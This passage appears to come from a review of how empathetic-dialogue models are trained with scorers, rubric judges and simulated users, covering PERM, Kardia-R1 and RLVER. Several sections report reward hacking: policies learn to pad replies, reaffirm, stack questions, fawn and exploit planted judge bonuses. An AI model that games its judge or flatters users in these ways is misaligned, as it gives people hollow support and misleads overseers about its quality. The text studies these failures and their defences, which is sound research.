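In both comparisons, the scorer that did better on the tests was worse to train with. A test uses a fixed set of replies, but a policy in training keeps producing new ones and moves towards whatever scores well. This can raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure, which is called reward hacking.

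With WorldPM as the scorer, reward hacking began within a few steps. The preferred replies in the training pairs were usually longer, and the scorer had learned to rely on length. Comparing each reply with a reference delayed the reward hacking from about 3,000 training samples to 4,000. Using a simple win or loss as the reward, instead of a probability, also delayed it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that single-number scorers are unstable and easy to exploit, but their experiment shows this for only one such scorer, which was trained on pairs with a strong length bias. The written-judgement scorer was also used alongside the humanlikeness scorer, which may have discouraged long, unnatural replies. The humanlikeness scorer that was given only the reply led to severe reward hacking even though it also produced written reasoning, so written reasoning does not reliably prevent this.

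The finished model, Echo-N1, succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, while its base model, Qwen3-32B, succeeded in none. The conversations ran for 12 to 45 turns and were scored on the same three kinds of need as in EMPA. However, the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written and graded the training replies. On the team's test of memory, consistency and common sense, the score fell from 45 to 35. Supervised fine-tuning caused that loss, and reinforcement learning recovered part of it.

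### Client, counsellor and outside judge

In *ESCRAG-R1*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make the labels cover more than warmth. GPT-5-chat scored each reply from three viewpoints. As the client, it rated whether the reply felt supportive and avoided lecturing. As the counsellor, it rated the strategy and the use of psychological theory. As an outside judge, it rated whether the reply suited the client and addressed the most pressing problem. The dataset includes only the 3,667 pairs in which the preferred reply was at least as good on all seven scores and better on three or more.

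The scorer was trained on these with the Bradley-Terry loss, plus a small penalty that keeps its scores near zero. The policy was then trained with GRPO. For each message, the policy drafted a reply, retrieved three similar examples from the preferred replies, and wrote a final version, which the scorer rated.

The scorer's contribution was modest. Supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples from GPT-4o raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score across the seven measures from 7.12 to 8.14 out of 10. Ordinary GRPO raised it to 8.35, and adding retrieval during both training and use raised it to 8.50. GPT-5-chat judged these results by the criteria it had used for the labels. Three psychology students also preferred the 7-billion-parameter version to GPT-4o with the same retrieval in 57 of 100 cases.

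Ordinary GRPO raised the score for empathy without lecturing by 0.60 points, for suiting the client by 0.31 and for addressing the main problem by only 0.12. The 7-billion-parameter version scored higher than GPT-4o with retrieval on empathy without lecturing (9.60 against 8.96) but lower on addressing the problem (7.65 against 7.96).

In one of the paper's examples, a client whose friends make hurtful jokes asks whether to keep seeing them. The reply from the model trained without retrieval includes an offer to discuss what boundaries the client might set. The full ESCRAG-R1 reply omits that offer and adds "you're not alone in this". Liu and colleagues count this as an improvement because it is warmer and avoids premature advice. But the client asked a direct question, and the warmer reply does less to help answer it.

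### What the labels cost and what they miss

Trained scorers can learn preferences that would be hard to write down as rules, and they are fast enough to score every reply in a training run. Echo-N1 reports that Gemini needed instructions thousands of tokens long to judge empathy well, which made it too slow and expensive. A scorer that researchers run themselves also stays the same throughout a project, whereas a company may update its model partway through.

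The main obstacle is the cost of good labels. The two therapists who checked PsychoCounsel-Preference each received $1,500, at about $60 an hour, for judging some 400 pairs and grading further replies. At that rate, having one therapist judge every pair in the dataset would cost roughly $100,000. This helps explain why the newer scorers are trained mostly on language models' judgements, with people checking a sample. Such a scorer can pass on the labelling model's preferences.

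Ordinary people's ratings would be cheaper than therapists', but lay raters often fail to notice when a reply endorses one side of a story. Expert criteria don't necessarily solve this, since neither the seven principles behind PsychoCounsel-Preference nor the seven scores in ESCRAG-R1 distinguish validating a client's feelings from agreeing with the client's account.

A single score also makes such faults hard to find. A score of 1.2 doesn't show whether the reply earned it through insight or an extra line of sympathy. A written rubric at least makes the criteria visible. The Echo-N1 team spotted its scorer's bias towards length by plotting the number of tokens in each reply, but to detect a bias towards warm, generic replies, someone has to read them with the seeker's situation in mind.

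## How can a written rubric supply the reward?

Researchers can also have a language model grade each reply against a rubric instead of training a scorer. This requires no human ratings, and researchers can change the standard by editing the rubric. But the grading model has to process every reply the policy writes, which pushes researchers towards cheap models.

Some rubrics are checklists of yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight, and the reward is the share of the total weight that a reply earns. PERM and Kardia-R1, which apply rubrics to empathy, use graded scores from the judge instead.

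### PERM and the empathy cycle

PERM (psychology-grounded empathetic reward modeling), which Wang and colleagues released in January 2026, takes its criteria from the empathy cycle, a theory the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard published in 1981. In this cycle, the supporter understands what the seeker is going through (resonation) and puts that understanding into words (expression), and the seeker then feels understood (reception). The cycle can break at any step. For example, a supporter may understand someone without showing it, or sound warm without having understood. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier rewards covered only one side, since PARTNER scored the reply and RLVER scored the seeker's reaction.

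In PERM, the policy reads the seeker's message and a short description of the seeker and the situation. It writes a private analysis of how the seeker feels, then a reply. GPT-4o-mini grades the result using four rubrics.

| Score | What the judge grades | Lowest marks | Highest marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonation (1–5) | The analysis | Contradicts the facts or invents an emotion | Explains why the event matters so much to this person |
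| Expression (1–5) | The reply | Sounds robotic | Reads like "a line from a great novel" |
| Reception (1–5) | The reply, as the seeker might take it | Feels intrusive or dismissive | Leaves the seeker moved and eager to go on talking |
| Bystander (0–100) | The reply, leaving empathy aside | Vague, padded or generic | Useful, clear, concise, neutral and accurate |

For the woman who failed her driving test, an analysis that only calls her sad would earn about 2 for resonation, because it names a feeling without a cause. Linking her sadness to the third failure would earn about 3. A higher mark would require explaining that her promise to the new employer makes this failure worse than the last two.

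The resonation and bystander rubrics partly conflict, because the first rewards inferences about hidden needs and the second penalizes assumptions about emotions or intent. The reception rubric gives its top mark partly for making the seeker want to keep talking, which is not the same as helping. The published prompt for expression also seems to contain a mistake. It gives the judge the analysis to grade, but in the reward formula the judge grades the reply.

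### Turning four scores into one reward

Wang and colleagues rescale all the marks to between 0 and 1. They combine the first three with a harmonic mean:

empathy = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception).

The bystander score then enters as a penalty with a weight of 0.5:

reward = empathy + 0.5 × (bystander − 1).

Suppose the policy analyses the woman's situation well and words its reply attractively, but the reply would leave her feeling lectured. The judge gives 0.8 for resonation, 0.8 for expression and 0.2 for reception. The ordinary average is 0.6, but the harmonic mean is 3 / (1.25 + 1.25 + 5), or 0.4. If the bystander score is 0.6, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which leaves a reward of 0.2.

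Wang and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that a reply can't make up for failing in one respect by excelling in the others. A reply that scores 0.2 on reception and 0.8 on the other two measures has the same ordinary average as one that scores 0.6 on all three, but its harmonic mean is 0.4 instead of 0.6. The formula also gives the largest reward for improving the weakest score. Raising reception from 0.2 to 0.4 would increase the harmonic mean from 0.4 to 0.6, while raising expression from 0.8 to 1.0 would increase it only to 0.41. Either change would add about 0.07 to an ordinary average.

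A score of zero would make the formula divide by zero. The judge's lowest mark is 1, so whether this can happen depends on how the marks are rescaled, which Wang and colleagues do not specify. If they divide each mark by 5, the lowest possible score is 0.2. If they rescale the marks so that 1 becomes 0, they need an extra rule, and the natural one is to set the harmonic mean to zero. Marks of 4, 4 and 1 would then give an empathy score of 0, compared with 0.4 if each mark is divided by 5.

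The bystander penalty is equivalent to a bonus of half the bystander score, because GRPO only compares replies to the same message and subtracting 1 from every bystander score doesn't affect training. Wang and colleagues add this term to the harmonic mean rather than including it in the mean, so a reply can still make up for a lack of empathy by being clear and useful, or for some padding by being very empathetic. A separate rule deducts 0.001 for every token beyond 768, so a reply of 900 tokens loses about 0.13.

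### PERM's results

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 opening messages from EmpatheticDialogues, after GPT-4o had added a persona and a fuller scenario to each. Training took less than six hours on four GPUs. Judge fees were under $30, far less than therapists' labels would cost. The table shows results on EQ-Bench 3, including results for versions of PERM with one score removed.

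| Training | Overall (0–100) | Depth of insight (0–20) | Warmth (0–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| Imitating GPT-4o-mini | 58.8 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| PARTNER's type of scorer | 59.7 | 12.1 | 11.2 |
| RLVER | 61.8 | 12.4 | 11.5 |
| General reward model | 62.3 | 12.7 | 11.6 |
| PERM | 66.6 | 13.8 | 12.7 |
| PERM without resonation | 62.3 | 12.4 | 11.8 |
| PERM without expression | 66.2 | 13.7 | 12.1 |
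| PERM without reception | 65.6 | 13.4 | 11.7 |
| PERM without bystander | 64.9 | 13.4 | 13.1 |

PERM gained 6.5 points overall, with a larger improvement in warmth than in insight. The comparison with RLVER is loose because Wang and colleagues tested the released RLVER model instead of training one on the same data. Participants in a user study generally preferred PERM's replies to the base model's.

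The choice of base model affected the score far more than the training did. PERM raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 53.8 to 63.3. The smaller but newer Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored 83.1 with no empathy training and 85.7 after PERM.

Some of the differences between versions of PERM are too small to interpret. When Wang and colleagues ran the untrained model eight times, its best score was 61.6, 1.5 points above the score in the table. Chance could therefore explain the 0.4-point drop from removing the expression score, and perhaps the 1.0-point drop from removing the reception score. It is much less likely to explain the 4.3-point drop from removing the resonation score. Without that score, PERM did no better than the general reward model, so most of its advantage came from grading the analysis.

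EQ-Bench may favour this kind of training. In one scenario that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a parent needs a manipulative teenager to do the dishes. The model has to write what each of them is thinking and feeling before deciding what to say. PERM rewards a very similar analysis.

The bystander score addresses the complaint that models offer warmth without substance. Without it, the warmth score rose from 12.7 to 13.1, but the score for combining emotional understanding with practical guidance fell from 13.4 to 12.5. Wang and colleagues report that with little or no bystander penalty, the policy drifted towards fawning replies that didn't solve the problem. The penalty's exact weight made little difference to overall scores, which stayed between 66.2 and 66.6 at weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0.

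Reception is the least reliable part of the design because no seeker reads the reply. Instead, GPT-4o-mini takes the seeker's role and predicts how a single message would make that person feel. It uses a description of the person, but has no access to what they would write back.

### Kardia-R1

In *Kardia-R1*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a rubric to train models to tailor their replies to a particular user. They collected and anonymised 671 public profiles from PersonalityCafe, an online community where people describe their personalities and interests. They then paired the profiles with situations from EmpatheticDialogues and had GPT-4o play the user, the supporter, and an evaluator that could make the supporter revise a weak reply. The resulting dataset, KardiaBench, contains 22,080 conversations averaging eight turns.

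The policy writes its output in four marked stages. It summarises what the user means, reasons about the user's state in light of the profile, names one of 32 emotions, and then replies. Yuan and colleagues first trained it to imitate the easier conversations in KardiaBench. They then used GRPO on the harder ones, with eight attempts at each turn and this reward:

reward = (format + emotion + rubric) / 3.

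The format score measures whether the four stages are present and correctly marked. The emotion score is 1 if the label matches the one in the dataset and 0 otherwise. For the rubric score, Qwen3-8B grades the final reply on relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency with the persona, and safety. If the five criteria count equally, empathy accounts for only a fifteenth of the reward.

Adding the scores lets a high score on one part make up for a low score on another, which PERM's harmonic mean limits. Suppose two attempts both have perfect format. The first names the right emotion but has a poor reply with a rubric score of 0.3, for a total reward of 0.77. The second names the wrong emotion but has an excellent reply with a rubric score of 0.9, and its total reward is only 0.63, so GRPO would favour the attempt with the poor reply.

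The emotion labels are also debatable. In one of the paper's examples, a married woman has refused the advances of a good friend's boyfriend. The dataset labels her emotion "caring", while Kardia-R1 labels it "faithful". Yuan and colleagues say the model's choice shows a better grasp of her values, but their own reward would score it as wrong.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GPT-5-mini gave the ratings, apparently out of 5.

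| Training | Correct emotion | Relevance | Empathy | Persona | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 3.22 | 2.59 | 3.75 | 4.49 |
| Imitation only | 66.4% | 3.67 | 3.74 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| General reward model | 44.9% | 3.43 | 3.10 | 4.12 | 4.51 |
| Kardia-R1 | 66.5% | 3.75 | 3.79 | 4.64 | 4.66 |

Imitation produced nearly all of the improvement in empathy. Reinforcement learning with the rubric added only 0.05 points to empathy, but 0.25 to consistency with the persona. With the small Gemma-2B model, relevance and safety were slightly lower after the rubric stage than after imitation alone. The rubric's clearest advantage is that it preserved what the policy had learned by imitation, whereas the general reward model did much worse on Qwen2.5-7B.

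Three psychology experts compared replies in 160 test cases and preferred Kardia-R1 to GPT-4o and to PsyLLM, a model built for counselling. They didn't compare Kardia-R1 with the version trained only by imitation, so their preferences don't show what the rubric contributed. The ratings of larger models look unreliable. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct received 1.18 for empathy, while the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, without further training, received 2.64. The larger model may have had trouble with the required format.

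PERM and Kardia-R1 both use largely fixed criteria, but Huang and colleagues point out that the support a person needs can change from one turn to the next.

### How policies exploit a judge

Judges miss some flaws in replies, and models trained with reinforcement learning tend to exploit this. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to predict the next line of everyday conversations. A copy of the same model judged how closely each prediction matched the meaning and information in the real line. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the trained model learned to write very long replies, keep reaffirming what the other speaker had said, and ask needless questions. It also repeated recent lines word for word and offered several possible replies in parentheses.

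In blind comparisons with the real lines, the untrained model won 36.5% of the time and the judge-trained models never won. Having the model reason first raised the judge's score from about 1.4 to 1.8 out of 2, but made its predictions of real human lines much worse. This matters for PERM and Kardia-R1, where the policy also reasons before replying. The task was different, though, and a judge that checks for complete information encourages long replies. The other habits may mislead a judge of empathy at least as easily, since reaffirmation resembles validation and any question can look like interest.

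In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately built flaws into a judge, because a judge's flaws are usually unknown. The judge added a bonus of 0.5 when a reply contained a chosen feature, such as a blessing or self-praise, and they tracked the score without the bonus separately. In six of eight experiments, Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus, and its total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, ordinary rubric training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the bonus for blessings raised it only to 43.2, and training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

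The policy found a feature sooner if good replies already tended to contain it. This suggests that if an empathy judge overrates stock sympathy, a policy would exploit that early, because many good replies include a little stock sympathy.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments closest to PERM's set-up, reported in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but on medical and science questions. Every 25 steps, they asked three stronger models to check the criteria for which the policy had just begun to get credit. On medical questions, the share of this new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training.

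GPT-4o-mini often gave credit to replies that met only half of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or were merely on the right topic. In the driving test example, such a judge might credit a reply for linking the woman's distress to her job when the reply only mentioned the distress.

PERM's improvement on EQ-Bench 3, which normally uses a judge other than GPT-4o-mini, suggests that its policy learned more than GPT-4o-mini's scoring quirks. Still, Mahmoud and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat a rising training reward as evidence of better support.

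### Defences

A stronger judge is harder to exploit. Gandhi and colleagues found that their policies' tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three stronger models rejected only 15–21% of the newly credited medical criteria, and the share did not grow.

But even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward bad answers if the rubric leaves something out. When they used the rubric, the three stronger models preferred the medical answers of the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something,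 such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% went to criteria about correctness or things to avoid. PERM's bystander score partly corrects this imbalance because it falls when answers are padded or repetitive.

Gandhi and colleagues tried blocking exploits one at a time, filtering out some simple tricks and adding a reward based on length, but the policy found others. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step to make the target harder to exploit. Leaving out 30–50% of the criteria worked best, raising scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on a hard version of HealthBench and 7% on a test of research questions. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs flaws in the rubric before training.

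A defence tested on counselling adds new criteria during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used it with a scorer trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, not with a rubric judge, but the penalties themselves are rubrics. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies and their scores, looks for bad habits that the scorer seems to reward, and may write a penalty for one. A smaller model then checks every new reply:

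reward = scorer's rating − 0.5 × number of penalties the reply triggers.

The system drops a penalty when no sampled reply triggers it any longer.

Without penalties, the policy learned to stack several questions in one message, restate the client's words at length and reassure excessively. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. In one example, a client says all they can do about stress is pray. The policy trained without penalties praises prayer, lists the client's troubles and asks whether they want to change the subject or keep going. The policy trained with penalties says it is glad they have prayer and asks what they are praying for about their grandfather.

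Baldo and colleagues tested both policies on MindEval, where one language model plays a patient for ten turns and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6. The policy trained without penalties peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, even though the scorer's ratings kept rising. The policy trained with penalties ended at 3.80, and two other judges also rated it higher at the end.

Two other remedies failed to stop the exploitation. Training on conversations with up to four of the policy's replies let the scorer see repetition, but MindEval scores still fell after an early rise. Baldo and colleagues retrained the scorer on about 15,000 extra pairs that targeted the habits they had found, but the policy then developed mostly different habits.

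Automatically written penalties can be wrong too. One penalises phrases such as "tell me if this misses the mark" as needless hedging. But a supporter who is guessing at someone's feelings has good reason to invite correction, and a policy that learns to omit these phrases may present its guesses as facts.

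## How can a simulated person's feelings supply the reward?

In PERM, no seeker replies to the message, so the judge has to estimate how one would take it. A simulated seeker can react within the conversation, answering coldly or ending it when a bad message irritates them.

RLVER trains a model on a simulated seeker's feelings, and its developers describe it as the first method to do so. It takes its characters from SAGE (Sentient Agent as a Judge), the simulator behind the Sentient Benchmark. The same group at the Chinese technology company Tencent developed both RLVER and SAGE.

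### Writing the character

Zhang and colleagues have a language model write most of the material for each SAGE character. For the persona, the model receives three personality keywords, three things the character might say to a friend, and an age. It then invents a name, a job, habits, hobbies and a way of speaking. The keywords include "anger", "suspicion" and "anxiety", so some characters are hard to please.

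The model writes the character's background, covering what happened and in what order, who is in conflict with whom, and what the character has already tried. It also lists the kinds of reply that will raise or lower the character's mood, which means that much of the scoring criteria is in place before the supporter writes anything.

The open goal is to have a heart-to-heart talk. The hidden intention is what the character really wants, which the character may hint at but not state. The table shows the eight intentions and how often each occurs in the Sentient Benchmark and in RLVER's training set.

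| What the character secretly wants | Test scenarios | Training scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that solves the problem | 15 | 58 |
| Guidance in reflecting on what happened | 13 | 66 |
| A critical analysis of the problem | 12 | 66 |
| An explanation of other people's behaviour | 11 | 60 |
| Deep empathy rather than mere comfort | 13 | 64 |
| Sincere praise for what they did | 13 | 57 |
| Someone to listen while they vent | 12 | 63 |
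| Agreement that they were not at fault | 11 | 66 |

The woman who failed her driving test could send the same opening message with almost any of these aims, so a supporter would have to work out which one she has from her later answers. Half of the training characters want advice, analysis or help with reflection, and about one in eight wants the supporter to take their side.

### Putting a number on a feeling

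By default, DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, plays the characters. After each reply from the supporter, it writes notes on what the supporter was trying to say, whether this fits the hidden intention, what the character is thinking, and how the character feels about the reply. It then changes the emotion score by up to 10 points in either direction. A second prompt uses the notes to write the character's next message.

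The score starts at 40 in the published examples. The character says thank you and goodbye when the score reaches the maximum of 100, and breaks off the conversation when it falls very low. Getting from 40 to 100 takes at least six replies.

The prompt defines "emotion" as a mixture of mood and involvement, which shows whether the character enjoys the conversation and is engaged in it. A score of 100 means the conversation went very well from the character's point of view, but it doesn't mean the character's problem is any smaller or that they will feel better tomorrow.

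In one published example, a character who goes to a lot of events says that something always seems to be missing. Four models answered this message, each starting from a score of 40. GPT-4o replied briefly, asking whether the character was looking for a deeper connection and what might be missing, which raised the score to 50. OpenAI's o3 listed four possible "gaps" with exercises for filling them, which raised the score to 45. DeepSeek-R1 suggested paying attention to moments that make the heart race, and the score fell to 35.

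Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst. It compared the character's emptiness to a missing link in its own knowledge base, and the score dropped to 30. The character answered that the analogy sounded impressive, but that every event ended with coming home to an empty house. That score seems reasonable, but it is less clear that a list of four gaps deserves ten points more than DeepSeek-R1's suggestion, and another reader might rank those two replies the other way around.

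### Checking the simulator

Zhang and colleagues ran ten models through 100 scenarios each and compared SAGE's final emotion scores with two other sets of ratings. The scores had a correlation of 0.82, out of a maximum of 1, with ratings on a 12-statement version of the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about how well a helper relates to a client. They had a correlation of 0.79 with ratings of how natural, attentive and connected the conversations were.

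These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because no person filled in the questionnaire. DeepSeek-V3 rated how well the 12 statements fitted the inner thoughts it had written for the character, and it rated the conversations using criteria that Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted. The correlations show that DeepSeek-V3's scores, notes and ratings agree with one another, and they could agree even if real people would have felt quite differently. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) calls this problem the "simulator gap", although it credits SAGE with calibrating its scores against human relationship scales.

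In a smaller check, four human annotators looked at 100 moments in conversations, with the same information as the simulator, and decided whether the character's score should go up or down. SAGE's scoring matched individual annotators' decisions 85% of the time on average and the majority decision 90% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another 79% of the time. When shown SAGE's reasoning, they found it reasonable in about 90% of cases.

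So DeepSeek-V3 follows the script for a character about as consistently as people do. But the annotators judged only the direction of each change, and a reward also depends on its size. And they were predicting the feelings of a fictional character whose wishes they could read, which is easier than knowing what a stranger in distress would feel.

The choice of simulator has little effect on which supporters rank highest. When the researchers used four different models to play the characters, the rankings of the ten supporters had correlations of 0.84 to 0.94. Average scores varied a lot, from 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 to 64.8 with GPT-4o. In spot checks, GPT-4o gave credit for surface reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 gave lower scores to generic comfort that didn't analyse the cause of the trouble. This difference may not matter much for ranking, but it could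 affect training, since a policy that practised on GPT-4o's characters might learn to give everyone surface reassurance.

### How RLVER trains on the score

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, turned SAGE from a test into a place to practise. (They are a different group from the developers of PERM.) The name stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards, and Wang and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Training repeats this cycle:

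1. The system picks one of the 500 training scenarios, and the character sends an opening message.
2. The policy, which starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes a reply.
3. DeepSeek-V3 updates the emotion score and writes the character's answer.
4. The exchange continues until the character is satisfied, the score falls to zero, or the conversation reaches its limit. The main text gives this limit as 10 turns, and the list of settings gives it as 8.
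5. The final emotion score, divided by 100, becomes the reward for the whole conversation, and PPO or GRPO adjusts the policy.

The policy has four conversations per scenario under GRPO and one under PPO. Wang and colleagues also add one term that keeps the policy's wording varied and another that trains it to imitate its own higher-scoring conversations.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the reward with a short conversation that goes badly. The character, whose score is 40, is baffled by the attitude of someone called Zhang. The policy's reply begins by restating the problem ("It sounds like Zhang's attitude is making ..."). The character answers that they have already tried everything the reply mentioned, and the score drops to 30. The policy then replies that it completely understands how the character feels. The character still can't figure Zhang out, and the score ends at 20.

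The reward is 20/100, or 0.2. The policy would have earned a higher reward, 0.4, if the character's mood had ended where it began. It would have earned 0.9 if the mood had ended at 90, whether it rose steadily or first sank to 10.

Wang and colleagues trained versions of the policy with and without explicit thinking. In the thinking version, the prompt tells the policy that it is chatting with a friend and should improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. Before each reply, the policy must write its thoughts about what to say and how in a marked block separate from the reply. If the block is missing or wrongly marked, a format check sets the reward to zero, however good the reply is. No part of the reward scores the thoughts themselves, whereas PERM grades the policy's analysis directly.

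### What "verifiable" means here

Wang and colleagues call their emotion scores verifiable, a term from training on mathematics and code, because each score follows from set reasoning steps based on the character's persona, the conversation so far and the character's goals. They also call the scores "deterministic". Anyone can read the notes behind a score to see why it rose or fell, which is impossible with a trained scorer that outputs only a number.

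This is a real advantage, but it is weaker than the name suggests. If a policy outputs 42 for 17 + 25, a program can do the addition and confirm the answer. Every correct program will get the same result, and a wrong answer can't pass by sounding good. No comparable calculation can determine whether a reply should raise a character's score by 3 points or by 8. DeepSeek-V3 judges that, and the large differences between simulators' average scores show that other models would judge differently.

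The only arithmetic in RLVER's reward is adding the change to the previous score. Even if DeepSeek-V3 always produced the same number for the same conversation, the score would be repeatable but not necessarily correct. "Inspectable" would describe the reward better than "verifiable", as long as someone checks the notes. Those notes explain a language model's judgement, and a poor judgement can come with a plausible explanation.

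### Results on Qwen2.5-7B

In the table, a success is a conversation in which the character's score reached 100, and a failure is one that ended below 10.

| Training | Sentient Benchmark | Successes | Failures | Mathematics | Coding | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 77.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
| PPO, no thinking | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 76.2 | 33.3 | 72.3 |
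| PPO, thinking | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 76.6 | 28.0 | 68.6 |
| GRPO, no thinking | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 77.4 | 30.0 | 72.1 |
| GRPO, thinking | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 75.2 | 29.3 | 69.7 |

The untrained model did very badly. If its characters started at 40, as in the examples, they felt much worse after talking to it. After PPO training with thinking, it scored 79.2, close to leading models of mid-2025 such as GPT-4o (79.9) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (82.4). Those models had only a brief general instruction to be emotionally intelligent, while RLVER's policy had been trained with its prompt on 500 similar characters.

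The policy also did far better than DeepSeek-V3, the model that supplied its reward. DeepSeek-V3 scored only 37.6 when Zhang and colleagues tested it as a supporter. The simulator's job is easier because its script includes what the character wants, while the supporter has to guess. A model can therefore supply a useful reward for conversations that it couldn't handle well itself.

Training had little effect on the policy's other abilities. With PPO and thinking, its math score fell by 1.2 points, or six problems out of 500. Its coding score rose by 1.3 points, and its instruction-following score fell by 1.8.

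The gains carried over only partly to casual conversation. Wang and colleagues built a second test with characters who want to chat about an interest or who wait passively for the other side to keep the conversation going. The best RLVER model had nearly matched the leading models on the Sentient Benchmark. On this second test, its score rose from 37.8 to 62.1, but all five leading models scored higher, between 64.7 and 83.3.

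The main test used the same simulator and the same kinds of character as the training, so it did not measure how well the gains hold up with other judges or real people. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, later applied RLVER three times to a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and its average score on the Sentient Benchmark rose from 53.9 to 72.0. This model had much less room to improve because it began 40 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B.

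Those three runs ended at 70.0, 72.2 and 73.8. Identical training can evidently produce scores nearly 4 points apart, so some of the smaller differences between RLVER's versions are hard to interpret.

### Thinking before replying

Explicit thinking raised the score by 17.5 points with PPO but by only 3.7 with GRPO. The GRPO difference could easily be chance. The PPO difference is too large to be chance, but part of it comes from a training run that went wrong. Wang and colleagues tracked progress on 30 test scenarios, where PPO without thinking suffered what they call a "catastrophic collapse" and finished at 56.7, compared with 79.7 with thinking. They argue that having to plan a reply keeps training stable.

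The prompts with and without thinking also differed in their other instructions. The one without thinking called for brief, casual replies with everyday words and interjections. The thinking prompt also called for a casual feel, but it had no instruction about brevity and included one to consider emotionally intelligent strategies. Some of the difference in the replies may come from these instructions.

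Wang and colleagues had a language model grade conversations from 1 to 5 on several abilities. For depth of empathy, a 3 means the model connects the user's feeling to the event that caused it, and a 4 means it puts into words a deeper feeling that the user hasn't stated. The model trained using PPO with thinking scored 3.56 for depth of empathy and 3.44 for insight into the user's central problem. The model trained using PPO without thinking did best at practical suggestions, scoring 3.77.

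The paper's example shows how the two versions differ and what they share. A character's boss and colleagues have dismissed the character's idea in a meeting, and the character secretly wants sincere praise and support. The thinking version replies that being cut off in public hurts because it is about respect as well as the idea. When the character asks what to do, it suggests speaking to the boss alone, presenting the idea again or taking time to rethink it. Later it praises the character's courage and calls speaking up "leadership".

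The version without thinking moves to practical help sooner. It proposes writing up the idea and going over the document together that evening. It also offers to grab a bite to eat and promises to be there clapping when the character presents, which a language model can't do. The prompt had described the conversation as a chat with a friend.

Both versions' replies contain praise but no question about what the idea was. The thinking version's reply credits the character with sound professional judgement, and the other calls the idea "really sharp stuff". A real colleague who wanted to help would probably ask about the idea before praising it, but this character wanted praise and said the encouragement helped.

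Wang and colleagues also conclude that PPO can reach higher peak performance while GRPO is more stable. The benchmark scores support this, but in the tracking on 30 scenarios, GRPO with thinking had the highest score, 83.8. The choice of algorithm seems to matter less than whether PPO has the thinking step to stabilize it.

### Why a harsher character taught less

Wang and colleagues built a harsher simulator to test whether a policy learns more from characters who are difficult to help. Its characters must never reveal their hidden aim, and their mood improves only when a reply addresses that aim. The standard characters are more receptive and may respond well to general encouragement even when it doesn't address their aim.

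The researchers measured the difference by giving both simulators the same conversations and replies. The standard characters reacted positively to 52% of the replies and the harsher ones to 33%. The harsher characters were also less open about their feelings and needs, scoring 64% for openness compared with 79% for the standard characters. The table shows how policies trained with PPO on each simulator performed when tested on both.

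| Policy | Trained on | Standard test | Harsher test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Standard characters | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Thinking | Harsher characters | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| No thinking | Standard characters | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| No thinking | Harsher characters | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training on harsher characters led to lower scores even on the harsher test, so a mismatch between training and test characters doesn't fully explain the result. Without thinking, the policy barely improved on the untrained model's score of 13.3.

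Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a strict, reserved character gives a policy too little feedback early in training. Nearly all of the policy's replies are poor at that stage. If the character rejects them all, the conversations end with similarly low scores, and the algorithm has little evidence that one way of replying is better than another. A more forgiving character rewards partly successful replies, which the policy can then build on.

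The skills that developed fit this account. With harsher characters, the thinking version still improved in insight and empathy but got worse at practical suggestions. Wang and colleagues think most conversations never reached the point where a suggestion would have been welcome. But the experiment can't separate the effects of strictness and reserve, because the harsher characters were both stricter and more reserved.

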